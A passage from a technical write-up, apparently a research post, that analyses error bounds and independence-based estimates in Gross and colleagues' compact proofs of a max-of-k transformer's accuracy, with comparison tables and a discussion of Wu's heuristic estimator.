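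If $a_k\ge0$, the $k$-th maximum on the right is $a_kR_k(B)$. If $a_k<0$, the maximum occurs where $B_{ki}-B_{kj}$ is smallest. Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of the difference, so its smallest value is $-R_k(B)$, and the term equals $a_k\cdot(-R_k(B))=|a_k|R_k(B)$. In both cases the term is $|a_k|R_k(B)$, which gives

$$\max_{i,j}\big((aB)_i-(aB)_j\big)\;\le\;\sum_k|a_k|\,R_k(B).$$

This holds for every row of $A$, and taking the largest value over the rows completes the proof.

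The proof discards the signs when it moves the maximum inside the sum. Before that step, the same pair of tokens is used for every $k$. Afterwards, each $k$ has its own pair, ordered to make its term positive, so the sign of $a_k$ no longer matters. Suppose both rows of $B$ are $(1, 0)$. With $a=(1,1)$, the product is $(2,0)$ and the row difference is 2. With $a=(1,-1)$, the two rows cancel and the row difference is 0. The inequality gives a bound of 2 in both cases. It applies the worst-case rule for sums to the 32 hidden coordinates, assuming that every term has its maximum size and the same sign.

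The inequality takes little computation because the spreads of $B$ don't depend on the row of $A$. If $A$ is $n\times m$ and $B$ is $m\times p$, the prover needs about $nm+mp$ operations, compared with $nmp$ for the product. Before taking the final maximum, the prover also has a separate bound for each last token, whereas a singular value gives one number for the whole matrix. The direct path EU is a product of only two matrices, so the prover can apply the inequality to it without multiplying any matrices.

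EQKE_err has four factors, which the prover must first combine into two. The chain can be split in three places, and Gross and colleagues try all three. Each option takes on the order of $vd^2$ operations, because the prover multiplies out the factors on each side of the split but skips the final $v^2d$ multiplication. (One list in their appendix gives this method a lower operation count, $vd$, which can't be right if it includes these partial products.) The saving is modest at this size. By simple arithmetic, preparing the two pieces takes about 100,000 to 130,000 multiplications, and the skipped step would take another 131,072. The advantage grows in proportion to $v/d$, which is only 2 here.

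For seed 123 the bound is 7.94, lower than the 10.7 from the largest singular value of the whole product. Removing two directions from all four factors lowers it to 5.67, but this bounds a different leftover, because the proof now computes the additional directions exactly. Dividing 5.67 by 1.85, the true row difference of the original leftover, probably makes the inequality look a little tighter than it is.

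Gross and colleagues also try to keep some of the signs. They split each column of $A$ into a summary value $H_k$, usually the column's average, and the deviations from it:

$$\Delta(AB)\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\sum_kH_k(B_{ki}-B_{kj})\;+\;\max_r\sum_k|A_{rk}-H_k|\,R_k(B).$$

The first term keeps its signs, which allows cancellation, and the worst-case bound applies only to the deviations. This helps when the rows of $A$ have a lot in common, but it barely changes the bounds for EQKE_err, which become 8.05 and 5.66. The first bound is slightly worse than before because the two maxima may come from different pairs of tokens. The peeling has already removed what the rows share, and the average row of EQKE_err has length only 0.025 (0.030 ± 0.012).

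The max row-diff bound uses the fact that, in this network, two tokens differ little in any one of the 32 hidden coordinates once the prover has removed the dominant directions. Gross and colleagues lack a comparable fact about how the query-side table, the query matrix and the key matrix combine. They have to multiply the three together to get a good bound, and they regard the $vd^2$ computation this requires as a measure of that missing understanding.

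### The recursive form

The prover can avoid even the partial products by applying the inequality repeatedly, starting from the right. First compute the spreads of the 32 rows of $A_4$. By the inequality, the spread of row $k$ of $A_3A_4$ is at most $\sum_l|(A_3)_{kl}|\,R_l(A_4)$. These 32 upper limits can then stand in for the true spreads when the prover brings in $A_2$, and the resulting 32 limits do the same for $A_1$. Writing $|A|$ for a matrix with all its minus signs removed, and $R(A_4)$ for the column of spreads, the result is

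$$\Delta(A_1A_2A_3A_4)\;\le\;\max_r\big(|A_1|\,|A_2|\,|A_3|\,R(A_4)\big)_r.$$

Each stage multiplies a matrix by a single column instead of by another matrix, so the whole calculation takes 4,096 multiplications and one scan of $A_4$, compared with about 229,000 multiplications for the full product. It uses each entry of the leftover factors once, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the number of weights.

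For seed 123, this bound is 97.06. It discards signs at all three junctions, whereas the bound of 7.94 discards them at only one, so it adds up all $32^3$ routes through the chain as if no two could cancel. Discarding signs at the two additional junctions raises the bound by a factor of 12, which works out to about 3.5 per junction, more than twice the loss per junction from multiplying singular values.

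### Comparing the bounds

Gross and colleagues give the bounds below for seed 123. They also give the spread across networks for all but the three max row-diff figures. The last two columns are calculated from their numbers. The gap is the worst-case bound divided by the true row difference of 1.85. The token steps are each bound divided by $\sqrt{32}$, the factor the network uses to scale its scores, and then by 1.236, the average increase in the scaled score for each step up in token value. Using seed 123's own slope of about 1.22 would raise these figures by about 1%.

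| Method | Cost grows like | Bound, seed 123 | Across networks | Gap to the true value (arithmetic) | Token steps (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out and read off the true value | $v^2d$ | 1.85 | 1.99 ± 0.68 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Twice the largest entry | $v^2d$ | 2.0 | 2.24 ± 0.80 (arithmetic) | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Max row-diff, two directions removed from every factor | $vd^2$ | 5.67 | not given | 3 | 0.81 |
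| Max row-diff | $vd^2$ | 7.94 | not given | 4 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the product | $vd^2$ | 10.7 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Frobenius norm of the product | $vd^2$ | 17 | 18.6 ± 2.7 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Product of largest singular values | $vd^2$ | 43 | 46.8 ± 4.2 | 23 | 6.2 |
| Recursive max row-diff | $vd$ | 97.06 | not given | 52 | 14 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | $vd$ | 2,732 | 2,670 ± 140 | 1,480 | 390 |

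The token steps show how much of the head's preference for large numbers the error could cancel under each bound. The true error is about a quarter of a step, so it can weaken the preference between neighbouring tokens but can't reverse it at the average slope. Under the recursive bound, the prover can only be sure that the head prefers the maximum when the competitor is more than about 14 below it. The Frobenius product allows an error of 390 steps, but the vocabulary only runs from 0 to 63, so this bound can't establish the head's preference between any two tokens.

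*Compact Proofs*, a set of talk slides (Gibson, Gross and colleagues, 2024), lists four of these values (1.8, 2.0, 5.7 and 97) under the heading "Compounding errors from lack of structure". However, the residue is equally unstructured in all four cases, and the values differ because of how much the prover multiplies out before bounding. The effect is clearest when the type of bound stays the same. Taking singular values after multiplying instead of before improves the bound by a factor of 4. For Frobenius norms the improvement is a factor of about 160, and for max row-diff, even the partial products improve it by a factor of 12 (arithmetic). Among the bounds that use the fully multiplied matrix, even the worst is within a factor of 10 of the true value.

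So the prover tightens the bound mostly by doing more computation. An explanation of how the factors combine could in principle replace some of that computation, but whether this matrix has a tight bound that takes little computation is a separate question. The choice of inequality still matters a great deal when multiplying the factors would take too much computation. With computation proportional to $vd$, the recursive max row-diff bound is 28 times tighter than the product of Frobenius norms.

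Across the 151 networks, the standard deviation of the true row difference is 34% of its mean. The corresponding figure is 24% for the largest singular value of the product, 9% for the product of the separate singular values, and 5% for the product of Frobenius norms (arithmetic). Since the leftover factors are nearly the same size across networks, most of the variation in actual error must come from how the factors combine. Bounds that measure each factor separately miss this, so they are almost the same for a network with a small error as for one with a large error.

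## Estimating the same residue under independence

The loosest worst-case bound on EQKE_err, a row difference of 2,732, uses only the Frobenius norms of the four leftover factors. The same four norms also give an independence-based estimate. Gross and colleagues publish the norms and multiply them, but they don't make this estimate, so all the estimates for EQKE_err here are calculated from their figures.

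### Inserting a random rotation

Errors in a sum can be uncorrelated, but the factors of EQKE_err are fixed matrices in a product, so we need to define "unrelated" for two matrices. One natural definition is that the singular vectors of one matrix have no particular relation to those of the next. We can model this by putting a random rotation $R$ between them, with every orientation equally likely. A rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so each matrix keeps its singular values and only the relative orientation of the two matrices becomes random.

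Let $A$ have singular values $\alpha_i$ with input directions $a_i$, and let $B$ have singular values $\beta_j$ with output directions $b_j$. These directions all lie in the $d$-dimensional space where the two matrices meet. Multiplying out the two decompositions gives

$$\|AB\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i^2\,\beta_j^2\,(a_i\cdot b_j)^2.$$

The squared norm of the product therefore depends on the singular values and on the squared overlaps between directions. With the rotation in place, each overlap becomes $a_i\cdot Rb_j$, where $Rb_j$ is a unit vector that is equally likely to point anywhere. Its squared components along any $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1. By symmetry they are all equal on average, so each averages $1/d$, and

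$$\mathbb{E}\,\|ARB\|_F^2=\frac1d\sum_i\alpha_i^2\sum_j\beta_j^2=\frac{\|A\|_F^2\,\|B\|_F^2}{d}.$$

The worst-case rule, $\|AB\|_F\le\|A\|_F\|B\|_F$, amounts to setting every squared overlap to 1, which is possible only if each matrix has a single pattern and the two patterns line up.

The two-dimensional example used earlier for singular values shows how the average works. $A$ stretches the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so its squared norm is 17. If $B$ does the same, the squared norm of the product is $16^2+1=257$. If $B$ stretches the second coordinate instead, the squared norm of the product is $4^2+4^2=32$. The rule gives $17\times17/2=144.5$, the average of the aligned and misaligned cases.

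The rule holds without any randomness if all $d$ singular values of $A$ are equal. $A$ then stretches every direction by the same amount, so $\|AB\|_F^2$ equals $\|A\|_F^2\|B\|_F^2/d$ however the two matrices are oriented. The closer the singular values are to equal, the less the estimate depends on the assumption about orientation. Removing the strongest patterns makes the singular values more equal, which makes the estimate more reliable and the worst-case bounds smaller. It also removes the component along the size direction, where the assumption is plainly false. Training had to align the four matrices along that direction for the head to prefer large numbers, and a random rotation would destroy that preference.

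### Three junctions

EQKE_err has four factors and so three junctions. With an independent random rotation at each, we can apply the rule three times:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A_1R_1A_2R_2A_3R_3A_4\|_F^2=\frac{\|A_1\|_F^2\,\|A_2\|_F^2\,\|A_3\|_F^2\,\|A_4\|_F^2}{d^3}.$$

The estimated norm is the square root of this, which is the product of the four norms divided by $d^{3/2}$. For seed 123, the product is 1,932 and $d$ is 32, so the estimate is $1{,}932 / 32^{3/2} \approx 1{,}932 / 181 \approx 10.7$. The measured norm is about 12. Across the 151 networks, the average product is 1,888, which gives an estimate of 10.4, compared with a measured average of 13.1.

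The worst-case product for seed 123 is about 160 times the measured norm, while the estimate is about 11% below it. This comparison makes the estimate look slightly better than it should, because a prover who also knows the largest singular values can prove a worst-case bound much smaller than 1,932. The inequality $\|AB\|_F\le\sigma_1(A)\|B\|_F$ gives a bound of $4\times1.4\times1.4\times10$, or about 78, so the true norm could have been anywhere between 0 and about 78.

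The worst-case product is larger than the independence-based estimate by a factor of $d^{3/2}$, or 181, for any product of four matrices whose inner dimensions are all 32, so this factor gives no information about the trained weights. The informative ratio is the measured norm divided by the estimate, which is 1.12 for seed 123 and 1.26 for the averages.

Those ratios are close to 1, but their excess over 1 is probably not due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that random rotations would move the norm only about 5% up or down, assuming the factors' singular values are spread as in random matrices of the same shapes. An excess of 12% in one network is therefore a little surprising. An average excess of 26% over 151 networks can't be chance, so neighbouring leftovers must be slightly more aligned than random directions. If the 26% excess is spread evenly over the three junctions, it corresponds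 to squared overlaps about 16% above $1/32$.

Some of this may come from using the wrong $d$. Each token table has lost two directions to peeling, which leaves 30, and the query and key matrices have each lost one, which leaves 31. If neighbouring factors lost the *same* directions, their leftovers meet in a smaller space and overlap more. The estimate is fairly sensitive to this because $d$ appears at all three junctions:

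| $d$ | Estimated norm, seed 123 | Estimated norm, average network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| 31 | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| 30 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Measured | about 12 | 13.1 ± 1.9 |

Peeling can't justify a $d$ below 31, though, because at every junction at least one of the two factors still has 31 directions. The average squared overlap therefore can't exceed $1/31$ unless the factors are aligned in some further way. Even with $d=31$, the measured norm is 7% above the estimate for seed 123 and 20% above it for the average network.

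Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator to revise its estimate when someone points out a relation, and replacing 32 with 31 is a small example. Here the argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, though they don't expect every valid argument to do so.

The estimate and the bound of 2,732 each take one pass through the 6,144 entries of the four factors, so the two answers differ only because they combine the norms by different rules.

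### From total size to the largest difference

A proof about attention needs the row difference, for which the estimate is worse. EQKE_err has $64\times64=4{,}096$ entries, so a norm of 10.7 corresponds to a root-mean-square entry of $10.7/64\approx0.17$, and the measured norm of 12 corresponds to 0.19.

Estimating an extreme entry from a typical one requires a further assumption about how the entries are distributed. The simplest is that they are independent draws from one normal distribution. In a row of 64 such draws, the largest and smallest values are on average 4.7 standard deviations apart. Among 64 such rows, the largest gap is typically about 6.3 standard deviations. That gives a row difference of roughly 1.1 from the estimated norm and 1.2 from the measured one, compared with a true value of 1.85.

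| Quantity | Worst case from the four norms | Estimate, seed 123 | Measured, seed 123 | Estimate, average network | Measured, average network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 1,932 | 10.7 | about 12 | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| Typical entry | 30 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Largest entry | 1,932 | 0.63 | just over 1 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Row difference | 2,732 | 1.1 | just under 1.85 | 1.0 | 1.99 |

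(The measured norms, largest entries and row differences come from Gross and colleagues, as do the worst-case norm and row difference. The rest is arithmetic, with $d=32$.)

Replacing the estimate of total size with the measured norm still gives only 1.2, so most of the shortfall remains. A row difference of 1.85 is nearly ten times the measured typical entry. If the entries were independent normal draws with equal variance, fewer than one matrix in a million would have a difference that large.

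The published figures show part of what is wrong with the normal model. The largest entry in the matrix is barely above 1 in absolute value, so a row with a difference of 1.85 must contain one positive and one negative entry, each at least about 0.8 in absolute value. Under the normal model, fewer than one matrix in ten should have even one entry that large. Two in the same row, with opposite signs, suggest that some rows have much larger entries than others. The estimate spreads the total evenly over 64 rows, but the 1.85 comes from the row with the largest difference.

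Multiplying matrices produces this unevenness even when they are unrelated. The largest singular value of EQKE_err is 7.6 and its Frobenius norm is 12, so a single pattern, a column times a row, accounts for about 40% of the sum of squared entries. In one 64 × 64 matrix of independent entries, the strongest pattern would account for about 6%. In a product of four matrices with independent entries and the shapes of the leftover factors, it would account for about 30%, according to the standard formula for large random matrices. The share is higher because each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound. A pattern's entries are large where a large column entry meets a large row entry, so the matrix has unequal rows and its entries have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

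Allowing for this removes only part of the shortfall. If each factor has independent normal entries, a rough calculation gives a row difference of about 7.5 times the product's typical entry instead of 6.3, which raises the estimate to between 1.25 and 1.4. The remaining shortfall could come from token vectors of very different lengths or from the slight alignment already seen in the norm. The published totals are not enough to separate these causes.

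Part of it would be easy to correct given the weights. Each row of $A_1$ is a 1 × 32 matrix, so the rotation rule applies to each token separately. A token whose leftover vector is twice as long as average gets an estimated row of errors twice as large. Computing 64 row lengths instead of one overall norm takes essentially no extra work.

Concentration inequalities don't fix the estimate either. For a matrix of this size, the Hoeffding limit is 4.9 times the typical entry, which gives 0.82 with the estimated typical entry and 0.92 with the measured one. The real matrix exceeds both. The limit doesn't strictly apply, because the routes that make up an entry aren't independent. Chebyshev's limit does hold, but it is 286 times the typical entry, or about 48, which is far looser than the worst-case bound of 7.94.

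An estimate that is too low makes the network look safer than it is, whereas a worst-case bound that is too high only understates the network's performance. The low estimate is harmless in this network because one token step is worth about 7 units of unscaled score, well above both 1.1 and 1.85. If the preference between neighbouring tokens were worth 1.5 in another network, the estimate would suggest that the errors can't reverse it when they can.

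Like the worst-case bounds that treat each factor separately, the estimate depends only on the sizes of the factors, so it barely helps identify which networks have large errors.

### Checking the estimate on the released weights

Gross and colleagues have released their code and a cache of the data it generated, so anyone can test the assumption about orientation directly. The first step is to compute the four leftover factors for seed 123 and check their norms, and the norm and row difference of their product, against the published values.

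The next step is to draw three random rotations, insert them at the junctions, multiply everything out, and record the norm, the largest singular value, the largest entry and the row difference. A standard way to draw a rotation is to fill a 32 × 32 matrix with independent normally distributed numbers and replace its columns with perpendicular unit vectors by a QR decomposition, fixing the signs so that no orientation is favoured. This method also produces reflections, which make no difference to the formula. Repeating the whole procedure a thousand times gives a distribution for each quantity, and the last step is to see where the real matrix falls in each one.

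The average squared norm over the repetitions should match the formula, so comparing the two checks the code. If the real norm of 12 is near the middle of the distribution of rotated norms, the leftovers behave as if their relative orientation were random; if it is above nearly all of them, the leftovers are aligned. Rotating one junction at a time would then show where the alignment is, and rotating only within the surviving 30 or 31 directions would separate the alignment from the effect of peeling.

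This procedure tests the row difference better than the normal model. Rotations preserve the length of every row of $A_1$ and every column of $A_4$, so the rotated products keep the differences in length among tokens that the normal model omits. If a typical rotated product has a row difference near 1.85, the assumption about orientation was adequate and the normal model caused the shortfall. If 1.85 is still extreme, the factors must combine in some special way.

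One network gives only weak evidence. With all 151, the tester can find the percentile of each network's real norm among its rotated versions. If orientations were random, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The published averages suggest that the percentiles will cluster near the top.

Gibson and colleagues list sampling beside heuristic arguments and fine-tuning as possible ways to deal with noise in compact proofs, and sampling is a serious competitor here. Multiplying a column of 64 random signs by $A_4$, then by $A_3$, $A_2$ and $A_1$, gives a vector whose expected squared length is exactly $\|\mathrm{EQKE\_err}\|_F^2$, however the factors are aligned. Each column takes 6,144 multiplications, about the same work as computing the four norms, and a few dozen columns would give the norm to within several per cent. At this size, that takes about as much computation as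 multiplying the matrices, but sampling takes relatively less as the matrices grow. The randomness comes from the computer, as in stochastic rounding, so the method needs no assumption about the weights.

Sampling measures the norm without explaining it. Christiano and colleagues draw this distinction more generally between simulations, which give the answer, and heuristic arguments, which give a reason to expect that answer unless some structure has gone unnoticed. The rotation formula predicts 10.7. Comparing a sampled value of 12 with that prediction points to alignment that nobody has described, which the sampled value alone would not reveal.

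### A published estimate for max-of-k

The closest published counterpart to this calculation is *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC also funded the compact-proofs work, and it is where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote about the presumption of independence. Wu estimates the *soft accuracy* of a max-of-k transformer, which is the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The transformer has the same vocabulary size of 64 and width of 32, but its input sequences contain ten distinct numbers.

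Wu multiplies out EQKE, EVOU and the other matrices exactly, so EQKE_err never appears. Independence comes in later, when the estimator propagates random inputs through the network. For each possible maximum $v$, it computes the distribution of the attention score for the maximum and for a randomly chosen other token. It stores each distribution as ten equally likely bins, each represented by its average. Apart from the binning, these distributions are exact.

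Wu first presumes independence at the softmax, treating the ten scores as independent draws. At the logits, the estimator presumes that a token's attention weight is independent of the amount that token adds to a logit, so it multiplies the two. It then adds the contributions as independent quantities. It treats the final softmax the same way, and averaging over $v$ gives the soft accuracy.

On the trained network, the estimate is 0.99992 and the true value is 0.99990. Wu also made 100 damaged copies by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every weight. On these copies, the estimate was on average about 2.5 percentage points higher than the value measured on 10,000 sampled inputs. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with this and noted that the estimator has few free parameters.

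ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes Wu's analysis as very roughly mirroring the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues, except that Wu's analysis approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The cubic proof takes on the order of $v^3$ operations for a vocabulary of size $v$, and it certifies an average accuracy of 0.914 for Gross and colleagues' own max-of-10 networks. The networks and the scores differ, so the comparison isn't strict, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap between the proof's shortfall of about 0.08 and the estimate's error of 0.00002.

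The estimate looks less precise when measured by failures. The network puts 0.00010 of its probability on wrong answers, and the estimate of 0.00008 is 20% too low. The estimates also overstated the damaged networks' performance, so Wu's errors have the same sign as the shortfall in the row difference. Binning probably contributes, because averaging within a bin hides the rare inputs on which the network fails, and using more bins consistently lowered the estimated performance.

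The second assumption, that a token's attention weight is unrelated to how much it boosts a wrong logit, may also contribute. Among the competing tokens, those just below the maximum receive the most attention, and each mainly raises its own logit. A wrong logit therefore gets its largest boost from a token that also has a large attention weight.

Wu's result supports presuming independence for the input tokens, whereas estimating the residue requires presuming it for the orientation of the leftover factors. The tokens are random because the definition of soft accuracy includes a distribution over inputs, and the only question is how far they remain independent inside the network. The orientation of the leftover factors is fixed by one set of trained weights. ARC's general argument for presuming independence, that it is hard to prove structure is absent, covers both cases. Wu's approach also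 takes more computation because it multiplies out the matrices, which the low-rank proofs try to avoid.

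## From error bounds to a certified accuracy

To turn the limit of 7.94 on the row difference into an accuracy, Gross and colleagues sort the 17 million input sequences into about 6,300 cases. They test each case once, under the worst conditions it allows, and count the sequences in the cases that pass.

### Following one case

Three numbers define a case: the largest token, the last token, and how many of the four tokens are below the maximum. In one case, the maximum is 40, the last token is 10, and three tokens, including the last, are below the maximum. The other two smaller tokens can each be anything from 0 to 39 and can occupy any two of the first three positions, so the case contains $3\times40^2=4{,}800$ sequences.

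When the largest token is 40, a 39 elsewhere in the sequence takes a lot of attention away from it. The prover therefore chooses a gap $g$ and tests only the sequences whose smaller tokens are all at most $40-g$. It counts the rest as wrong answers. The proof lists the gaps as data and only has to check that each one works.

Let $w$ be the smallest share of attention that the 40 can receive. In seed 123, full attention to the maximum puts the right logit at least 7 ahead for most sequences, while full attention to a smaller token can put a wrong logit about 43 ahead. Suppose that the direct path and the position terms can together take away another 1.5 (an assumed figure). The right logit is then sure to win if

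$$7w-43(1-w)-1.5>0,$$

which requires $w>0.89$.

The residue affects $w$. The 40's scaled score leads the best competitor's by about $1.22g$, and a residue with row difference at most $B$ can reduce that lead by $B/\sqrt{32}$. If all three competitors are as attractive as the best one, then

$$w=\frac{1}{1+3e^{-x}},\qquad x=1.22\,g-\frac{B}{\sqrt{32}},$$

and the case passes when $x$ exceeds 3.19. The table gives the smallest gap that works for several of the earlier figures for the residue. Everything after the second column is arithmetic from typical values, so it illustrates the procedure and doesn't reproduce the published proof.

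| Figure used for the residue | Row difference | Gap needed | Sequences certified, of 4,800 | Share of all inputs if every case needed this gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence-based estimate (not a proof) | 1.1 | 3 | 4,332 | 88% |
| True value | 1.85 | 3 | 4,332 | 88% |
| Max row-diff | 7.94 | 4 | 4,107 | 83% |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 5 | 3,888 | 77% |
| Product of largest singular values | 43 | 9 | 3,072 | 59% |
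| Recursive max row-diff | 97.06 | 17 | 1,728 | 32% |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 2,732 | none works | 0 | about 0% |

With a gap of 4, the two free tokens can each range from 0 to 37, but the published algorithm counts only 0 to 36, which gives $3\times37^2=4{,}107$ sequences. This total is valid but slightly low. The last column uses a shortcut. If every case has the same gap $g$, the certified share of all inputs is almost exactly $((65-g)/64)^4$.

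The independence-based estimate of the row difference was 40% too low, but it leads to the same gap as the true value because gaps are whole numbers and both errors are small compared with one token step. The worst-case bounds reduce the certified accuracy gradually, since a wider gap can compensate for a larger attention error until the gap exceeds the vocabulary size.

For seed 123, Gross and colleagues certify an accuracy of 0.6354 by applying the max row-diff inequality to both the attention scores and the direct path. Switching only the attention scores to the recursive version lowers this to 0.2927. The shortcut formula predicts the same drop if a uniform gap widens from about 8 to about 18. The two error bounds differ by about 13 token steps, so this rough model slightly overstates the loss.

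### What each proof certifies

The averages below cover all 151 networks. In the cost column, $v$ is the vocabulary size, $d$ the width and $k$ the sequence length.

| Proof | Cost grows like | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{k+1}kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 |
| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 |
| Sub-cubic | $v^2k^2+v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 ± 0.033 |
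| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | same | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 ± 0.080 |
| Low-rank attention scores (QK) | $v^2k^2+vd^2+v^2d$ | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 ± 0.035 |
| Low-rank QK, singular values only | same | $2^{22}$ | 0.284 ± 0.072 |
| Low-rank direct path (EU) | $v^2k^2+vd+v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 ± 0.062 |
| Low-rank EU, singular values only | same | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 |
| Quadratic QK | $v^2k^2+vd+v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 ± 0.037 |

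The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on a property of softmax that Gross and colleagues prove in an appendix. If a sequence contains two different smaller tokens, say 12 and 30, one of the two ways to replace one with a copy of the other makes a given wrong logit at least as strong as before. Repeating this step shows that the worst sequences are "pure", meaning they contain the maximum, the last token and at most one other value. The prover therefore tests each possible third value separately. If 38 of the 40 values below the maximum pass in the example case, every mixture of those 38 passes too, and the count is again $3\times38^2$. The proof also assumes the worst-case token order.

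Testing every competing token for every maximum and last token takes on the order of $v^3$ steps. The sub-cubic proof avoids this by testing all values below the gap together, but then it has to take several worst cases separately. The attention share $w$ comes from the competitor that draws the most attention, while the 43 comes from the competitor with the worst effect on the logits once the head attends to it, and these may be different tokens. The wrong logit can also change from term to term. One may come closest to the right logit when the head attends to the maximum, another may gain the most from the smaller tokens, and a third may gain the most from the direct path. In a real sequence, a single wrong logit has to exceed the right one, and it rarely has all of these advantages.

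The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out every matrix, so it has no residue to bound, and these separate worst cases alone lower the certified accuracy by 25 percentage points. Bounding the leftover attention scores by max row-diff lowers it by fewer than 3 more, and the recursive bound then lowers it by another 36. An independence-based figure for EQKE_err could therefore bring the quadratic proof back up to about 0.70, but reaching 0.9992 would also require a less pessimistic treatment of the tokens and logits.

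The accuracy of 3.4 in a million is about 57 sequences out of 17 million, almost certainly ones made of four identical tokens. The algorithm handles the 64 such sequences without using the bound on the direct path, and the copying circuit works for tokens above roughly 6, which leaves 57. Every other case fails because a wider gap can't compensate for an error in the direct path. Even if the maximum receives all the attention, its logit leads by a fixed amount, so the case fails at every gap if the bound on the direct path exceeds this lead.

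For the attention scores, using singular values alone still certifies an accuracy of 0.284. Part of the drop from 0.675 probably comes from also leaving out mean+diff, since increasing the error from 7.94 to 10.7 should lower the certified accuracy by only a few points.

### The mean+diff trick

Mean+diff doubles the sub-cubic bound, from 0.349 to 0.702, at almost no computational cost. It applies when two terms share a variable and the prover can't afford to examine all the variables together. Suppose the right logit's lead is $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, with these values:

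| | $f(x_1,y)$ | $f(x_2,y)$ | $g(y,z_1)$ | $g(y,z_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 10 | 11 | −9 | −8 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The lead is 1 at both values of $y$ ($10-9$ and $0+1$), so the right logit always wins. A prover who minimises the terms separately gets 0 for $f$ and −9 for $g$, which gives a lower bound of −9. This combination would require $y$ to be $y_2$ in the first term and $y_1$ in the second.

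To avoid this, the prover averages $f$ over $x$, which gives 10.5 for $y_1$ and 1 for $y_2$, and adds these averages to $g$ before minimising:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g]\;\ge\;\min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)]\;+\;\min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)].$$

The first minimum is $10.5-9=1.5$ and the second is $0-1=-1$, so the bound is $1.5-1=0.5$, which is enough to certify the answer. The inequality holds for any values, but it only helps when $f$ depends much more on $y$ than on $x$.

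In the sub-cubic proof, the shared variable is the wrong logit. The direct path mostly favours large outputs whatever the last token is, so its average over last tokens captures most of its effect on each logit. The prover adds this average to the maximum token's contribution, logit by logit, and takes a separate worst case only over the small deviations from it. Gross and colleagues also apply the trick to the attention shares, and report that omitting it there loses about 19%.

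The trick uses a correlation that the prover knows about. In the example, $f$ and $g$ move in opposite directions as $y$ changes, so even treating them as independent would overestimate how much their sum varies. Before using the square-root rule, a researcher should remove shared terms like the one involving $y$, just as the prover removes the size direction before estimating the leftover.

### Longer sequences and other networks

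Gross and colleagues apply the same proofs to networks trained on inputs of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. These networks have too many possible inputs to check by brute force, so the third column gives accuracies estimated from sampled inputs in every row but the first.

| $k$ | Brute-force operations | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Cubic operations | Sub-cubic bound | Quadratic QK bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
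| 4 | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ | 0.702 | 0.316 |
| 5 | $2^{54}$ | 0.9990 | 0.941 | $2^{26}$ | 0.705 | 0.354 |
| 10 | $2^{86}$ | 0.9988 | 0.914 | $2^{28}$ | 0.674 | 0.392 |
| 20 | $2^{148}$ | 0.995 | 0.884 | $2^{29}$ | 0.561 | 0.322 |

The cubic proof for 20 tokens runs in under two minutes. The cubic proof's operation count grows by a factor of 16 from 4 tokens to 20, while the brute-force count grows by a factor of $2^{101}$. With ten tokens and the vocabulary doubled to 128, the cubic bound is still 0.882.

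The quadratic bound is surprisingly stable. If every case with 20 tokens needed a gap of 17, the proof would certify only $0.75^{20}$ of the inputs, or 0.3%, but it certifies 32%. The longer-sequence networks must therefore need much smaller gaps in many cases. They may have learned a steeper preference for large tokens, since the maximum has to stand out from up to 19 other tokens, but the published bounds don't show whether they did.

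Adding layers is a harder problem than adding tokens. Talk slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) list growth that is exponential in the number of layers as an open problem, with induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text) as a toy model for studying it. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, later work has produced non-vacuous proofs for transformers trained on modular addition and on more general group operations. The paper identifies the labour of writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle to larger models. It proposes deriving the proof from a sparse crosscoder, which learns a dictionary of features shared across a network's layers.

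### Do better explanations give tighter bounds?

At a fixed proof length, a more accurate explanation should leave a smaller residue and so give a higher certified accuracy. Gross and colleagues test this across the 151 networks. They measure how close EQKE is to rank one by the ratio of its first singular value to its second, which averages 620, and compare this with the certified accuracy as a fraction of the true accuracy. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line is

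$$\frac{b}{\bar s}=0.00020\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}+0.44,\qquad R^2=0.41.$$

The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks, but a change of one standard deviation in the ratio (130) moves the bound by only 2.6 percentage points. The same strategy gives an $R^2$ of 0.37 for 5 tokens, 0.23 for 10 and 0.22 for 20.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The best-fitting strategy is one of several in the plot. And when a proof bounds the leftover by a singular value, a network with a smaller second singular value gets a tighter bound almost by construction. Seed 123 also runs against the trend. Its ratio of about 500 is below average, yet it reaches 0.784 with max row-diff on the attention scores, against an average of 0.661 ± 0.035.

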